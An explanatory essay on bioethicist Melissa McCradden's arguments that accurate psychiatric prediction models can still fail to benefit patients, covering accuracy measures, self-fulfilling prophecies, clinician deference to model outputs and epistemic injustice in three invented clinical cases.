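# Melissa McCradden on evidence, accuracy and benefit in psychiatric AI

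## McCradden's work and what prediction models in psychiatry do

Melissa McCradden is a bioethicist who studies how hospitals should test and use artificial intelligence. She has a doctorate in neuroscience from McMaster University and a master's degree in bioethics from the University of Toronto. She was the first postdoctoral fellow in AI ethics at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. She worked at SickKids as a bioethicist from 2019 to 2024, and from 2022 she was also its director of AI in medicine. She then moved to Adelaide. Her University of Adelaide staff page, *APrf Melissa McCradden*, lists her as AI Director of the Women's and Children's Health Network since 2024 and its Deputy Research Director since 2025. She is also a deputy director and fellow of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, and she still sits on the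 SickKids research ethics board.

McCradden's position is that a model can predict a psychiatric outcome accurately and still do patients no good. Two of her papers deal with prediction in psychiatry. *When is accuracy off-target?*, which she wrote alone, appeared in *Translational Psychiatry* in 2021. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, written with Hui and Buchman, appeared online in December 2022 and in print in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2023. In the second paper, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) examine what happens when clinicians rank a model's output above their own judgement and the patient's account. Their argument is conceptual, with three invented clinical cases and no data. They cite the 2021 paper for the point that a model may do its task reliably even though the task is only part of what a good decision requires.

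Psychiatry is a small part of what McCradden has published. Much of the rest concerns fairness and clinical evaluation, where she raises similar concerns. In *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, a conference abstract of February 2020, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues examined "algorithmic fairness", the attempt to limit the effect of prejudice on a model by adjusting its calculations. They warned that people may mistake fair predictions for fair health outcomes. In *Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence*, McCradden, Stephenson and Anderson (2020) proposed that familiar concepts from research ethics should guide the move of AI tools into care. She has since worked on international reporting guidelines for trials of medical AI. She also set up Project CANAIRI, which tests whether AI tools work in real hospitals, according to the University of Adelaide's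 *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025). The title of her 2025 paper with Mjaye Mazwi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, *Can an accurate model be bad?*, is a general form of the question in her psychiatric work.

### What the models take in and what they predict

A prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's diagnosis, risk or response to treatment from data. Researchers fit it to the records of people whose outcomes they know, then apply it to new patients. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate a patient's present state, such as whether she is depressed, from prognostic models, which estimate a future outcome, such as a relapse or a response to a drug. Prognosis is harder because the links between predictors and outcome can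 change over time, and the model may use only what a clinician would know on the day of the prediction.

McCradden and her co-authors list electronic health records, rating scales (questionnaires that turn symptoms into a score), brain images, social media and sensors as sources of data for psychiatric prediction models. Some systems analyse the wording and sentiment of what a person types on a phone. In suicide research, though, most of the data come from health records, insurance claims and national registries, according to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025). This review pooled 53 studies, 44 of them from 2020 or later, covering 35 million records and about 249,000 occurrences of suicide or self-harm.

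Besides suicide, researchers try to detect or forecast depression and psychosis. The studies in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models in Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder* predict relapse, mood state and everyday functioning. Others predict whether a depressed patient will improve on a treatment, or which antidepressant would suit that patient best. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, found 19 studies with samples from 49 to 77,226 people, but many of them drew on the same few clinical datasets, so the evidence on antidepressant choice is thinner than the number of studies suggests.

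Costa and colleagues build a model step by step, and their example shows how much depends on choices made before any calculation. They wanted to estimate, at the start of pregnancy, how severe a woman's depressive symptoms would become. Their data came from a survey of 5,372 pregnant women in 13 countries. The outcome was the score on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-question self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 30.

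The dataset held more than 83 variables, and they kept 15. They excluded the most informative variable, an anxiety questionnaire, because the women completed it at the same time as the depression form and a clinic would not have it in advance. A regression method that shrinks the weight of weak predictors to zero then reduced the 15 to nine. In the finished model, a history of mental health problems raises the predicted score by 2.89 points, while ten extra years of age lower it by 0.3.

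When they tested this and two similar methods on women whose data had not been used to fit the models, the typical error was between 5.3 and 5.6 points. That is a large error on a scale where 13 is a common cut-off for clinically significant symptoms. The survey was also cross-sectional, so it measured the predictors and the outcome at the same time. The researchers chose predictors that a clinic could know early, but properly testing the forecast would require following women through pregnancy.

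### Why psychiatry finds them attractive

In many branches of medicine, a doctor can check a diagnosis against a biomarker, a measurable biological sign of disease such as blood sugar in diabetes. Psychiatry has had little success in finding reliable ones. McCradden and colleagues make this point about the long search for markers in brain scans, citing an article from 2009. Newer work on genetics does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Costa and colleagues describe genetic prediction models that perform poorly in people without European ancestry, who are scarce in the data used to build the models. One study they cite concluded that a genetic score for schizophrenia was more strongly associated with ancestry than with schizophrenia.

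Clinicians diagnose from symptoms, behaviour and mainly what patients tell them, and the patient's account and the clinician's assessment do not always agree. The profession wrote the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* to make diagnosis more uniform, but McCradden and colleagues report the view of some scientists and clinicians that two people can receive the same diagnosis without sharing a single symptom. For example, if a diagnosis requires any three symptoms from a list of eight, one patient can have the first three and another the last three. The Research Domain Criteria, a framework that cuts across the existing diagnoses, was one attempt to start again on a sounder basis.

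A system that finds patterns in thousands of records is appealing because it might sort patients into groups that respond to the same treatment, and because it seems more objective than an interview. McCradden and her co-authors, though often critical, grant that AI may help reduce differences in diagnosis by race or ethnicity, and that it could make screening large numbers of people affordable.

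There is also a real need for prediction models in psychiatry. Only about one in ten women with clinically significant depressive symptoms around the time of birth receives mental healthcare, according to Costa and colleagues. In suicide prevention, new models have a low standard to beat. Spittal and colleagues note that risk scales have predicted poorly for half a century, which is one reason many clinical guidelines advise against using them.

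The weakness of psychiatric diagnosis also limits what "accurate" can mean. Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the recorded outcomes or labels, and in psychiatry the label is often somebody's judgement. Costa and colleagues reviewed 22 recent studies of mental health prediction and found that most took their outcomes from questionnaires that participants filled in themselves. A model that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce the questionnaire's faults. Deaths and hospital visits are harder to dispute as outcomes. Spittal and colleagues counted only suicides and self-harm treated in hospital, although this misses self-harm that never reaches a hospital.

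### How researchers measure accuracy

Many models estimate a probability for each patient. To act on these estimates, a clinic chooses a threshold and flags every patient above it. In the pregnancy data, the model gave a 41-year-old woman with no history of mental health problems a 0.227 probability of depression. It classed her as not depressed, but her questionnaire score showed that she was. A threshold of 0.2 would have flagged her, along with an unknown number of women who were well.

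Three measures describe how a model performs at a given threshold:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. In Spittal and colleagues' pooled results for suicide, studies that followed whole groups of patients showed a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, and about 0.7% of patients died by suicide within a year. Applied to 100,000 such patients, those figures give the following results.

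| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 315 | 4,965 | 5,280 |
| Not flagged | 385 | 94,335 | 94,720 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 315 out of 5,280, or 6%. About 94 of every 100 flagged patients would not have died by suicide that year, and the model would have missed more than half of those who did. Yet it classifies 94.7% of all patients correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would do better, at 99.3%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns against relying on overall accuracy because, when an outcome is rare, a model can score very well by always predicting that it will not happen.

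The 6% is low mainly because suicide is rare, even among patients. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of the group that has the outcome. Spittal and colleagues worked through a hypothetical model whose flag falls ten times as often on people with the outcome as on people without it. Used to predict suicide in the general population, it has a positive predictive value of 0.1%. For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm the value is 17%, and for repeated self-harm in that same group it is 66%. The model is equally good at telling people apart in all three settings.

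For the same reason, a model can look better in a study than it is. Some researchers assemble a sample in which half the people have the outcome. In such a sample, the model in the table, unchanged, would have a positive predictive value of 90%.

Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For suicide, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.69, so the person who died had the higher score in roughly seven pairs out of ten. For self-harm, the figure was 0.80 in studies that followed groups of patients and 0.93 in case-control studies, which compared selected cases with selected controls. Part of that gap may come from easy comparisons. One case-control study compared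 emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, two groups that a psychiatrist seldom has to tell apart.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should go on to have the outcome. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then understate everyone's risk by half. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises against clinical use of a model that ranks patients well but has poor calibration and no demonstrated advantage over existing strategies.

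These figures mean little unless researchers tested the model on patients whose data they did not use to build it. A model can fit the quirks of one sample and fail on another. Of the 22 studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, only four tested their model on external data, and five reported no test on separate patients. Spittal and colleagues judged just three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

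### Clinical benefit

A tool has clinical benefit if patients do better when clinicians use it than they would without it. The accuracy measures only compare a model's outputs with what happened to the same patients, so a researcher can calculate them from old records even if the model never affected anyone's treatment. *Beyond AUC* recommends decision curve analysis as a further step, which comes somewhat closer to measuring benefit. It weighs correct flags against false alarms and compares the result with other strategies, such as treating everyone. But the "net benefit" it reports is still calculated from predictions and known outcomes, and does not measure whether using the tool helped anybody get better.

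For the pregnancy model, evidence of clinical benefit would mean that women in clinics using it ended up less depressed than similar women in clinics without it. That depends on many things besides the nine predictors, including the predicted score at which a clinic refers women to its mental health service. Referring every woman who scores 10 or more could overload the service, while referring only those who score 13 or more could leave many women without the care they need. Costa and colleagues let each facility choose the threshold based on its resources and the benefit it expects.

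## Why an accurate prediction may not help the patient

A prediction affects a patient only if someone acts on it. In the pregnancy example, a high score would help a woman only if the score was right, her clinic did not already know she was at risk, the clinic then made a better decision about her care, and the treatment worked. Accuracy measures cover only the first of these conditions.

Judging by how McCradden and colleagues cite it, McCradden's 2021 commentary makes a similar point, that the task a model does well may be only part of the decision. Their example, from work led by Maia Jacobs, is an algorithm that predicts which patients will stop taking an antidepressant. Clinicians thought such a tool could be highly useful, but it covered only some of what they consider when they prescribe. A patient may keep taking a drug that doesn't improve her mood, and the drug she is least likely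 to stop taking may be a bad choice if she has heart disease.

### From a flag to a prevented event

Suppose a model screens 100,000 patients for an event, such as a suicide attempt, that 0.5% of them will have within a year. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. It flags 400 of the 500 patients who will have the event and 9,950 of the others. Of the 10,350 patients it flags, 3.9% will have the event.

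Suppose a clinic treats everyone the model flags, none of whom would otherwise have had the treatment, and the treatment prevents a fifth of their events. The clinic then prevents 80 events. If the treatment does not work, it prevents none. A researcher who tested the model on old records would report the same accuracy in both cases.

The conditions multiply:

events prevented = events correctly flagged × share of those patients not already treated × share of the rest whom clinicians treat because of the flag × share of events the treatment prevents.

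The result is 80 only if both middle terms are 1. If clinicians were already treating 60% of the 400 patients and acted on the flag for only half of the rest, the result would be 400 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 16 events.

Patients flagged by false alarms also receive the treatment. If it seriously harmed 1% of patients, treating all 10,350 would harm about 104 people to prevent 80 events. The risk is probably much lower than 1% for a follow-up phone call, but it may not be for a compulsory hospital admission.

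### Models that learn from psychiatrists' diagnoses

Like a model trained on questionnaires, a model trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses learns to reproduce its labels, including their faults. In *AI and mental health*, Van Oosterzee (2024) calls models trained on experts' judgements "expert mimicry" systems. One of her examples distinguished the brain scans of depressed people from those of healthy people with an accuracy of 79–83%. Psychiatrists had made the diagnoses, so the figure measures how often the model agreed with them. A patient would get the same diagnosis from the model as from a consultation, and it would be no better a guide to which treatment would help her.

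Van Oosterzee argues that if a model trained on brain scans found the biology behind a diagnosis and so outdid the psychiatrists it learned from, nobody would be able to tell. Suppose psychiatrists mislabel 20 patients out of 100. Scored against their labels, a model that classed every patient correctly would get 80%, while one that copied all 20 mistakes would get 100%. To recognise the better model, researchers would need a second set of labels based on the cause of the illness, and for most psychiatric disorders the cause is unknown.

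Researchers can reduce ordinary mistakes by asking several doctors to label each case, or by keeping only the diagnoses that still stood three months later. Neither method helps when the diagnosis itself groups together people who need different treatments. Van Oosterzee would rather train models on outcomes that researchers can check, such as suicide attempts or a patient's response to a drug.

She also concludes that models trained on diagnoses will bring patients no real benefit. That seems too strong for places with few psychiatrists, where a model that cheaply reproduces an ordinary diagnosis might get someone treated who would otherwise go without. The benefit would come from better access to care, though, and only if treatment were available.

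### New information and a reason to act

In *From models to tools*, Mechelli and Vieira (2020) argue that a useful clinical tool in psychosis must give clinicians information that an ordinary assessment would not, and that this information must influence how they manage the patient. A tool that distinguished people with psychosis from healthy volunteers would not meet the first condition, even if it never made a mistake, because clinicians can already do that. They report that the vast majority of published studies made this comparison.

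They also point out that a tool can be useful without being very accurate. When a decision is a toss-up that clinicians later correct by trial and error, an improvement from 50% to 70% might be worth having. But they expect a model to be less accurate in clinics than in research, because people who volunteer for studies tend to be less ill and have fewer other conditions than clinic patients.

A prediction can influence a treatment decision without improving it. In *Precision psychiatry*, Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2025) imagine a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of gaining weight on an antipsychotic. The psychiatrist cannot tell from this figure whether to change the drug or recommend exercise, because the model has learned which characteristics are associated with weight gain and cannot estimate what would happen if somebody changed one of them. They note that yellow-stained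 fingers strongly predict lung cancer, but a manicure is unlikely to prevent it. They conclude that models that do not account for causes "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse".

In a commentary with the same main title, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call this conclusion overstated. They argue that a clinician with an intervention that works on average can offer it to the people at highest risk without knowing why their risk is high. One of their examples is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians could respond to a high score with more frequent follow-up or treatment for substance misuse.

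The screening example supports them. Among 10,350 patients chosen at random, about 52 would have the event if untreated, and treating all 10,350 would prevent about 10 events. Treating the 10,350 flagged patients prevents 80.

This comparison assumes that the treatment prevents the same fraction of events in high-risk patients as in everyone else. If the patients at highest risk respond least, much of the advantage disappears. A trial that reports only an average effect cannot show whether this assumption holds, and I think this is the main point of disagreement. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that a clinician choosing between treatments, or deciding whether to treat at all, needs causal methods.

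### When a good model makes patients worse off

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a model can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk. Its main example comes from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and it treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. Without the treatment they die even sooner, and the model's predictions still look accurate.

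In their definitions, a model comes with a threshold, and clinicians treat the patients whose predicted probability is above it. The model is harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under this policy than under the old one. It is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once clinicians act on it. The proofs assume a very simple clinic:

- The outcome either happens or does not, and patients either get the treatment or do not.
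- The model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth.
- Clinicians used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only one of the groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

In an invented example, a clinic gives therapy to 2,000 depressed patients in two groups of 1,000. In the first group 70% recover, and in the second 40%. A model predicts both figures correctly. Because the clinic is short of therapists, it then offers therapy only to the first group, which has the better outlook, and recovery in the second group falls to 20%. Overall recovery drops from 55% to 45%, so 200 fewer people get better.

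Meanwhile the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the loss of therapy has widened the gap between the two groups' recovery rates. The share of recovered patients who were in the first group rises from 700 out of 1,100 to 700 out of 900, and the share of unrecovered patients who were in the second rises from 600 out of 900 to 800 out of 1,100. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of these two shares.

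Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the AUC never falls when a treatment helps both groups and clinicians reserve it for patients with a good outlook. If everyone used to get the treatment, the new policy also harms the group that loses it. The model's accuracy on old data makes no difference to either result. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. This is a precise "yes" to the question in McCradden's 2025 title, *Can an accurate model be bad?*

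The reverse also happens. Suppose two equal groups of untreated patients relapse at rates of 60% and 20%, and a clinic starts treating the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 40%. Overall relapse drops from 40% to 30%, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.62, because the groups are now more alike. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping. What a change in AUC means depends on whom clinicians treated before and whom they treat now:

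| Clinicians now treat | Clinicians used to treat | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Good calibration is not a reliable sign of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model well calibrated on old data stays so after deployment only if clinicians treat everyone as before, or change treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. In the therapy example, the model predicted that 40% of the second group would recover, but only 20% now do, so it is no longer well calibrated. It would have stayed calibrated if therapy had never helped them. The researchers call a model that stays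 calibrated useless for treatment decisions. That is right about the outcome the model predicts, but stopping an ineffective treatment can still spare patients its side effects and free a therapist for somebody else.

The table is only a rough guide to real clinics, because few psychiatric services treat everyone or no one and most models produce a range of scores. The paper leaves those cases to later work. The harmful pattern is less likely when a suicide model directs extra care to people who were getting none, because it would occur only if the extra care made them worse. The danger is greater where a service rations treatment by expected success.

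Such rationing can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model predicts that patients who have had a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, the hospital stops offering them ECMO. ECMO might later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because none of them would be receiving it.

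### What clinicians did with recommendations

The clinics in these examples always follow their models, but real clinicians may not. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment, from August 2019, with 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants. Most were psychiatrists.

Each clinician chose a drug for 17 written cases, 12 of which came with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations, eight good and four bad, but presented them as the output of a machine-learning model. For each case, five experts had rated 24 antidepressants as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). The clinician's score was the experts' most common rating for the chosen drug.

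The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.384 with a good one, a difference that could be due to chance. With a bad one, their average fell to 0.299, a statistically significant drop, and the drop was larger when the bad recommendation came with a short explanation. Across all 12 cases with recommendations, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without them. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667.

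The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, whether the advice was good, bad or absent. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

The simulated model was designed to be wrong a third of the time, so these scores can't be used to predict how clinicians would do with a current system. The cases were also fictional, and the score measured agreement with five experts from the north-eastern United States rather than any patient's recovery. Still, Jacobs and colleagues showed that a recommender can be far more accurate than the clinicians using it without changing their average performance.

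### Can better information make a decision worse?

An obvious objection is that a prediction should never do harm, because a clinician can always ignore it. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* traces the case for statistical prediction back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, and cites a 1970 review which found that statistical predictions in psychopathology were at least as accurate as clinicians' own.

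Decision theory supports a version of this objection. If information is free, and a person understands exactly what it means and always chooses the best option given it, then receiving it cannot make the expected result worse. But clinics do not always meet those conditions. In the antidepressant experiment, bad recommendations lowered clinicians' scores even though the clinicians could ignore them.

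The therapy clinic made a different mistake. Its model correctly predicted how many patients in each group would recover with therapy, but to ration therapy well the clinic also needed to know how many would recover without it. Suppose 65% of the first group would recover without therapy. Therapy then adds five percentage points to the recovery rate in that group and 20 in the second. If the clinic can treat only half its patients, it should choose the second group, because 52.5% of all patients would then recover, compared with 45% if it treated the first.

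Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These are harder to build because, when the data come from ordinary care, researchers must assume they have measured everything that affected both which treatment patients got and how they fared. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption.

Some predictions can help without changing the choice of treatment. Mechelli and Vieira suggest that a patient who learns that a drug is very likely to work for her may put up with its side effects for longer and be less likely to stop taking it.

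Otherwise, greater accuracy helps most when clinicians cannot already tell who is at risk, when they have a treatment that works for the people the model flags, and when they will act on the flag. In the screening example, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% would prevent 90 events instead of 80. Raising the specificity from 90% to 95% would prevent no more events but would spare 4,975 people an unnecessary treatment.

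## What happens when a prediction outranks the patient's account

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians usually did not choose the drug that the simulated model recommended. McCradden, Hui and Buchman worry about the opposite habit of treating a model's output as a better source of knowledge than clinical judgement and the patient's account. They call this epistemic privileging and argue that it can harm patients however reliable the model is.

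### Why clinicians may defer to a model

A model can seem more objective than an interview, so a clinician who wants to practise evidence-based medicine may feel obliged to follow it. McCradden and colleagues add that some clinicians may fear legal liability if they overrule a model, and that this pressure may grow if such tools become standard practice. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on computer output, and cite evidence that a wrong output can lead some clinicians to abandon a first judgement that may have been right.

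Clinicians who treat a model's outputs as better knowledge than their own give the model the status of an expert. Some of that status passes to whoever owns the technology. In one survey that McCradden and colleagues cite, over half the respondents thought hospitals with a surgical robot were better than hospitals without one. The model can also become a "third wheel" in the consultation, a phrase they take from the psychologist Stefano Triberti and his co-authors. Decisions may stall because nobody can explain a recommendation, or the doctor and patient may not know whether the final decision rests with the doctor or the software.

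Clinicians may also reject a prediction rather than defer to it. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting a system's outputs even after watching it perform well. It is most common among users who are experts in the field, who have seen the system make a mistake, or who cannot see how it works. Psychiatrists could easily meet all three conditions. The antidepressant experiment showed some of both reactions, since bad advice still lowered clinicians' scores. Which reaction is more common probably varies between clinics, and McCradden and colleagues give no figures for psychiatry.

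### What an explanation can settle

A clinician who knew why a model had produced a score might know when to overrule it. Some models are simple enough to interpret directly, like the pregnancy model with its nine predictors. For more complex models, developers often add a post hoc explanation, in which a second algorithm tries to show why the model made a particular prediction. McCradden and colleagues doubt that this helps much. They cite work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others, who found no reliable way to tell whether such an explanation applies to the individual patient or only describes how the model works in general.

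The problem is worse in psychiatry because there is so little to check an explanation against. If software diagnoses a collapsed lung from an X-ray and highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see that something has gone wrong. If it predicts a high suicide risk and lists "history of suicidality" as the reason, the explanation sounds plausible, but no test can show whether that history is contributing to the patient's present state. Such an explanation may only make a clinician more confident. A 2019 study McCradden co-wrote found that clinicians tend to see explanations as a way to justify their decisions.

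Even a correct explanation of a prediction would not show whether using the prediction helps anyone. McCradden and colleagues draw a comparison with psychiatric drugs, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that patients benefit, although nobody knows exactly how the drugs work.

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar comparison, with aspirin and lithium, but used it to defend accurate models that nobody can interpret. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that insisting on accuracy can be lethal too, because patients benefit only if clinicians use a model and interpret it properly. A slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand may therefore do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of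 opaque ones.

Hatherley and colleagues agree with McCradden's group that accuracy is not enough on its own. They also share its doubts about post hoc explanations, partly because an explanation gives the reasons for a judgement without showing that the judgement is good. The two groups differ in how much they expect from models that are transparent from the start.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show one limit of transparency. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients so that they would know what caused kidney disease in their data, then trained a model to predict it. The model was well calibrated on 100,000 more simulated patients, with an AUC of 0.80. A standard explanation method ranked an insulin prescription as the most important predictor, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions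 and the disease, but the researchers had left it out of the model. A doctor who took the explanation as advice and stopped the insulin would have harmed the patient.

Carriero and colleagues point out that the same mistake is possible with a fully transparent model, because it too has learned only which things occur together. Transparency can still be useful in a more limited way. If a clinician can see that a low risk score depends mainly on an old diagnosis, she can ask whether that diagnosis has anything to do with why the patient came in today.

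### Two kinds of injustice and three cases

McCradden and colleagues describe the harm to patients with two terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Testimonial injustice means believing a speaker less than they deserve, for example because of a stereotype. People may assume that someone with a mental illness is confused or emotionally unstable and discount what she says about her own symptoms. Hermeneutical injustice means that a person is unfairly hindered in understanding or communicating an experience because the concepts for it are lacking. Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, a woman might have had no better word than "flirting" for what a colleague was doing to her.

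Their three invented cases are all about testimonial injustice.

In the first example, a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts, low mood and anxiety, and asks for treatment. A model that ranks patients by urgency gives the patient a low score. It relies on an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder and gives little weight to the patient's reasons for being at higher risk than usual. The staff refer the patient back to their outpatient team. McCradden and colleagues accept that an emergency department is not always the right place for such a patient, but think a clinician should decide that after an evaluation.

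The second patient is having surgery after which doctors would normally prescribe opioids. Software in the local prescription monitoring programme, a database of who has received controlled drugs, rates her as being at high risk of opioid use disorder. She explains that she has chronic pain from endometriosis, that she has managed it with opioids for over a decade without trouble, and that nothing else works. Her doctor knows the algorithm is widely used, concludes she is an unreliable narrator, and refuses to prescribe them.

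The third patient has agreed to let an app scan their social media for signs of suicidality and alert their psychiatrist. After a day of grim news, the patient shares an article with a joke about jumping off the balcony. The psychiatrist calls the patient in, and the patient denies feeling suicidal. The psychiatrist still feels obliged to apply for a mandatory evaluation in hospital because of the alert.

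In the first case, the patient reports a danger that the model scored as low, while in the third, the patient denies a danger that the app detected. A clinician who always acted on whichever was more alarming, the patient's account or the prediction, would help the first patient but still send the third to hospital. In both cases, the patient's own account makes no difference to the decision.

The opioid case is close to real practice. In some American jurisdictions these programmes include machine-learning risk scores, and some doctors may have to consult the programme or risk losing their licence. In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) argues that the scores also cause hermeneutical injustice, because an automated system has partly taken over interpreting the patient's situation.

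Models may carry hermeneutical injustice in other ways. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) retell the story of Holly, who heard voices that she found positive and meaningful. Her psychiatrist ordered a brain-wave test and told her she was hallucinating. A model trained on her records would learn the diagnosis but not what the voices meant to her. Patients seldom get to correct this during design. Slack and Barclay cite a review which found that only four of 132 studies of data-driven mental health tools substantially involved people with experience of mental illness.

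Clinicians can pass on prejudice without being prejudiced themselves. McCradden and colleagues note that medical records may contain biased diagnoses and stigmatising descriptions of patients. People who have trouble getting care may also appear in the data only once they are severely ill, so a model learns to associate their group with severe illness.

### Epistemic humility

McCradden and colleagues propose epistemic humility as the remedy, which means treating a judgement as tentative and weighing scientific evidence, professional judgement and the patient's experience together. In the emergency case, a humble clinician would accept that the patient's distress is real. If there were room, she would admit the patient despite the low score. Otherwise she would arrange follow-up phone calls, adjust the patient's medication and get them an earlier outpatient appointment. A clinician without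 this humility would accept the score and never explore why it differed from the patient's account.

Humility also requires the clinician to ask whether the patient disagrees, because some patients will not say so unprompted. After being turned away, the emergency patient may start to doubt their own mind. Katarina Grim, who studies shared decision-making, has reported that some patients stay silent because clinicians have treated them as unreliable before, or because they fear being labelled difficult.

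Deferring to one patient can disadvantage others, though. Hospitals rank patients by urgency because they cannot see everyone at once, and a bed given to one patient is unavailable to the next. McCradden and colleagues acknowledge this with the phrase "should resources allow", but they do not discuss how a clinician should choose when several patients report the same distress, or how much weight she should give each consideration in their principle.

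They object to the uncritical belief that a model's output is more reliable than human judgement. They do not rank human judgement above AI, and they do not rule out using AI in psychiatric decisions, since it may help with diagnosis and screening.

### If the model does know better

Some psychiatrists expect that belief to become justified. *Will artificial intelligence eventually replace psychiatrists?* (Brown, Story and colleagues, 2019) presents a debate in which Christian Brown and Giles Story argued that computers would soon surpass psychiatrists at diagnosis and treatment planning, and that with enough data an AI would understand a patient better than her psychiatrist does. They cited evidence that people can be more honest with a computer than with a human. They predicted that patients would choose AI because it would be available at any hour and would not hand them on to a new doctor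 every few months.

Their opponents, Janaina Mourão-Miranda and Justin Baker, replied that disputed diagnoses leave no firm standard for judging a diagnostic model, much as Van Oosterzee argues. They also pointed out that an AI misses much of what matters in a patient's life. It may perform poorly when a patient behaves unlike anyone in its training data, whereas a psychiatrist can fall back on common sense.

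In 2019, Brown and Story conceded that AI could not yet converse flexibly enough to hold a psychiatric interview. Chatbots now converse fluently, and Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* that some people already use them in place of a human therapist. Their review of 101 articles found ten main ethical themes, with privacy and safety the most common. Epistemic injustice was not among them, and philosophers have only begun to extend the argument to chatbots.

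Even if Brown and Story are right, their case rests on what patients would choose, and none of the three patients chose to have a score override their own account. The third agreed to an app that could alert a psychiatrist, but did not agree that the alert should count for more than the conversation that followed. A better model would make fewer mistakes about suicide or addiction, which is a strong reason to consult it. But greater accuracy would not settle how much pain the surgical patient should put up with to avoid a small risk of addiction.

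### Injustice or bad practice?

Other critics accept that clinicians should listen to patients but doubt that "epistemic injustice" is a useful name for the failure to do so. This dispute began before AI was involved. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, claimed that people with mental disorders are even more vulnerable to this injustice than people with bodily illnesses. One of their examples is a young man whose psychiatrist thought he was deluded when he said, truthfully, that he was related to the Soviet leader of the time.

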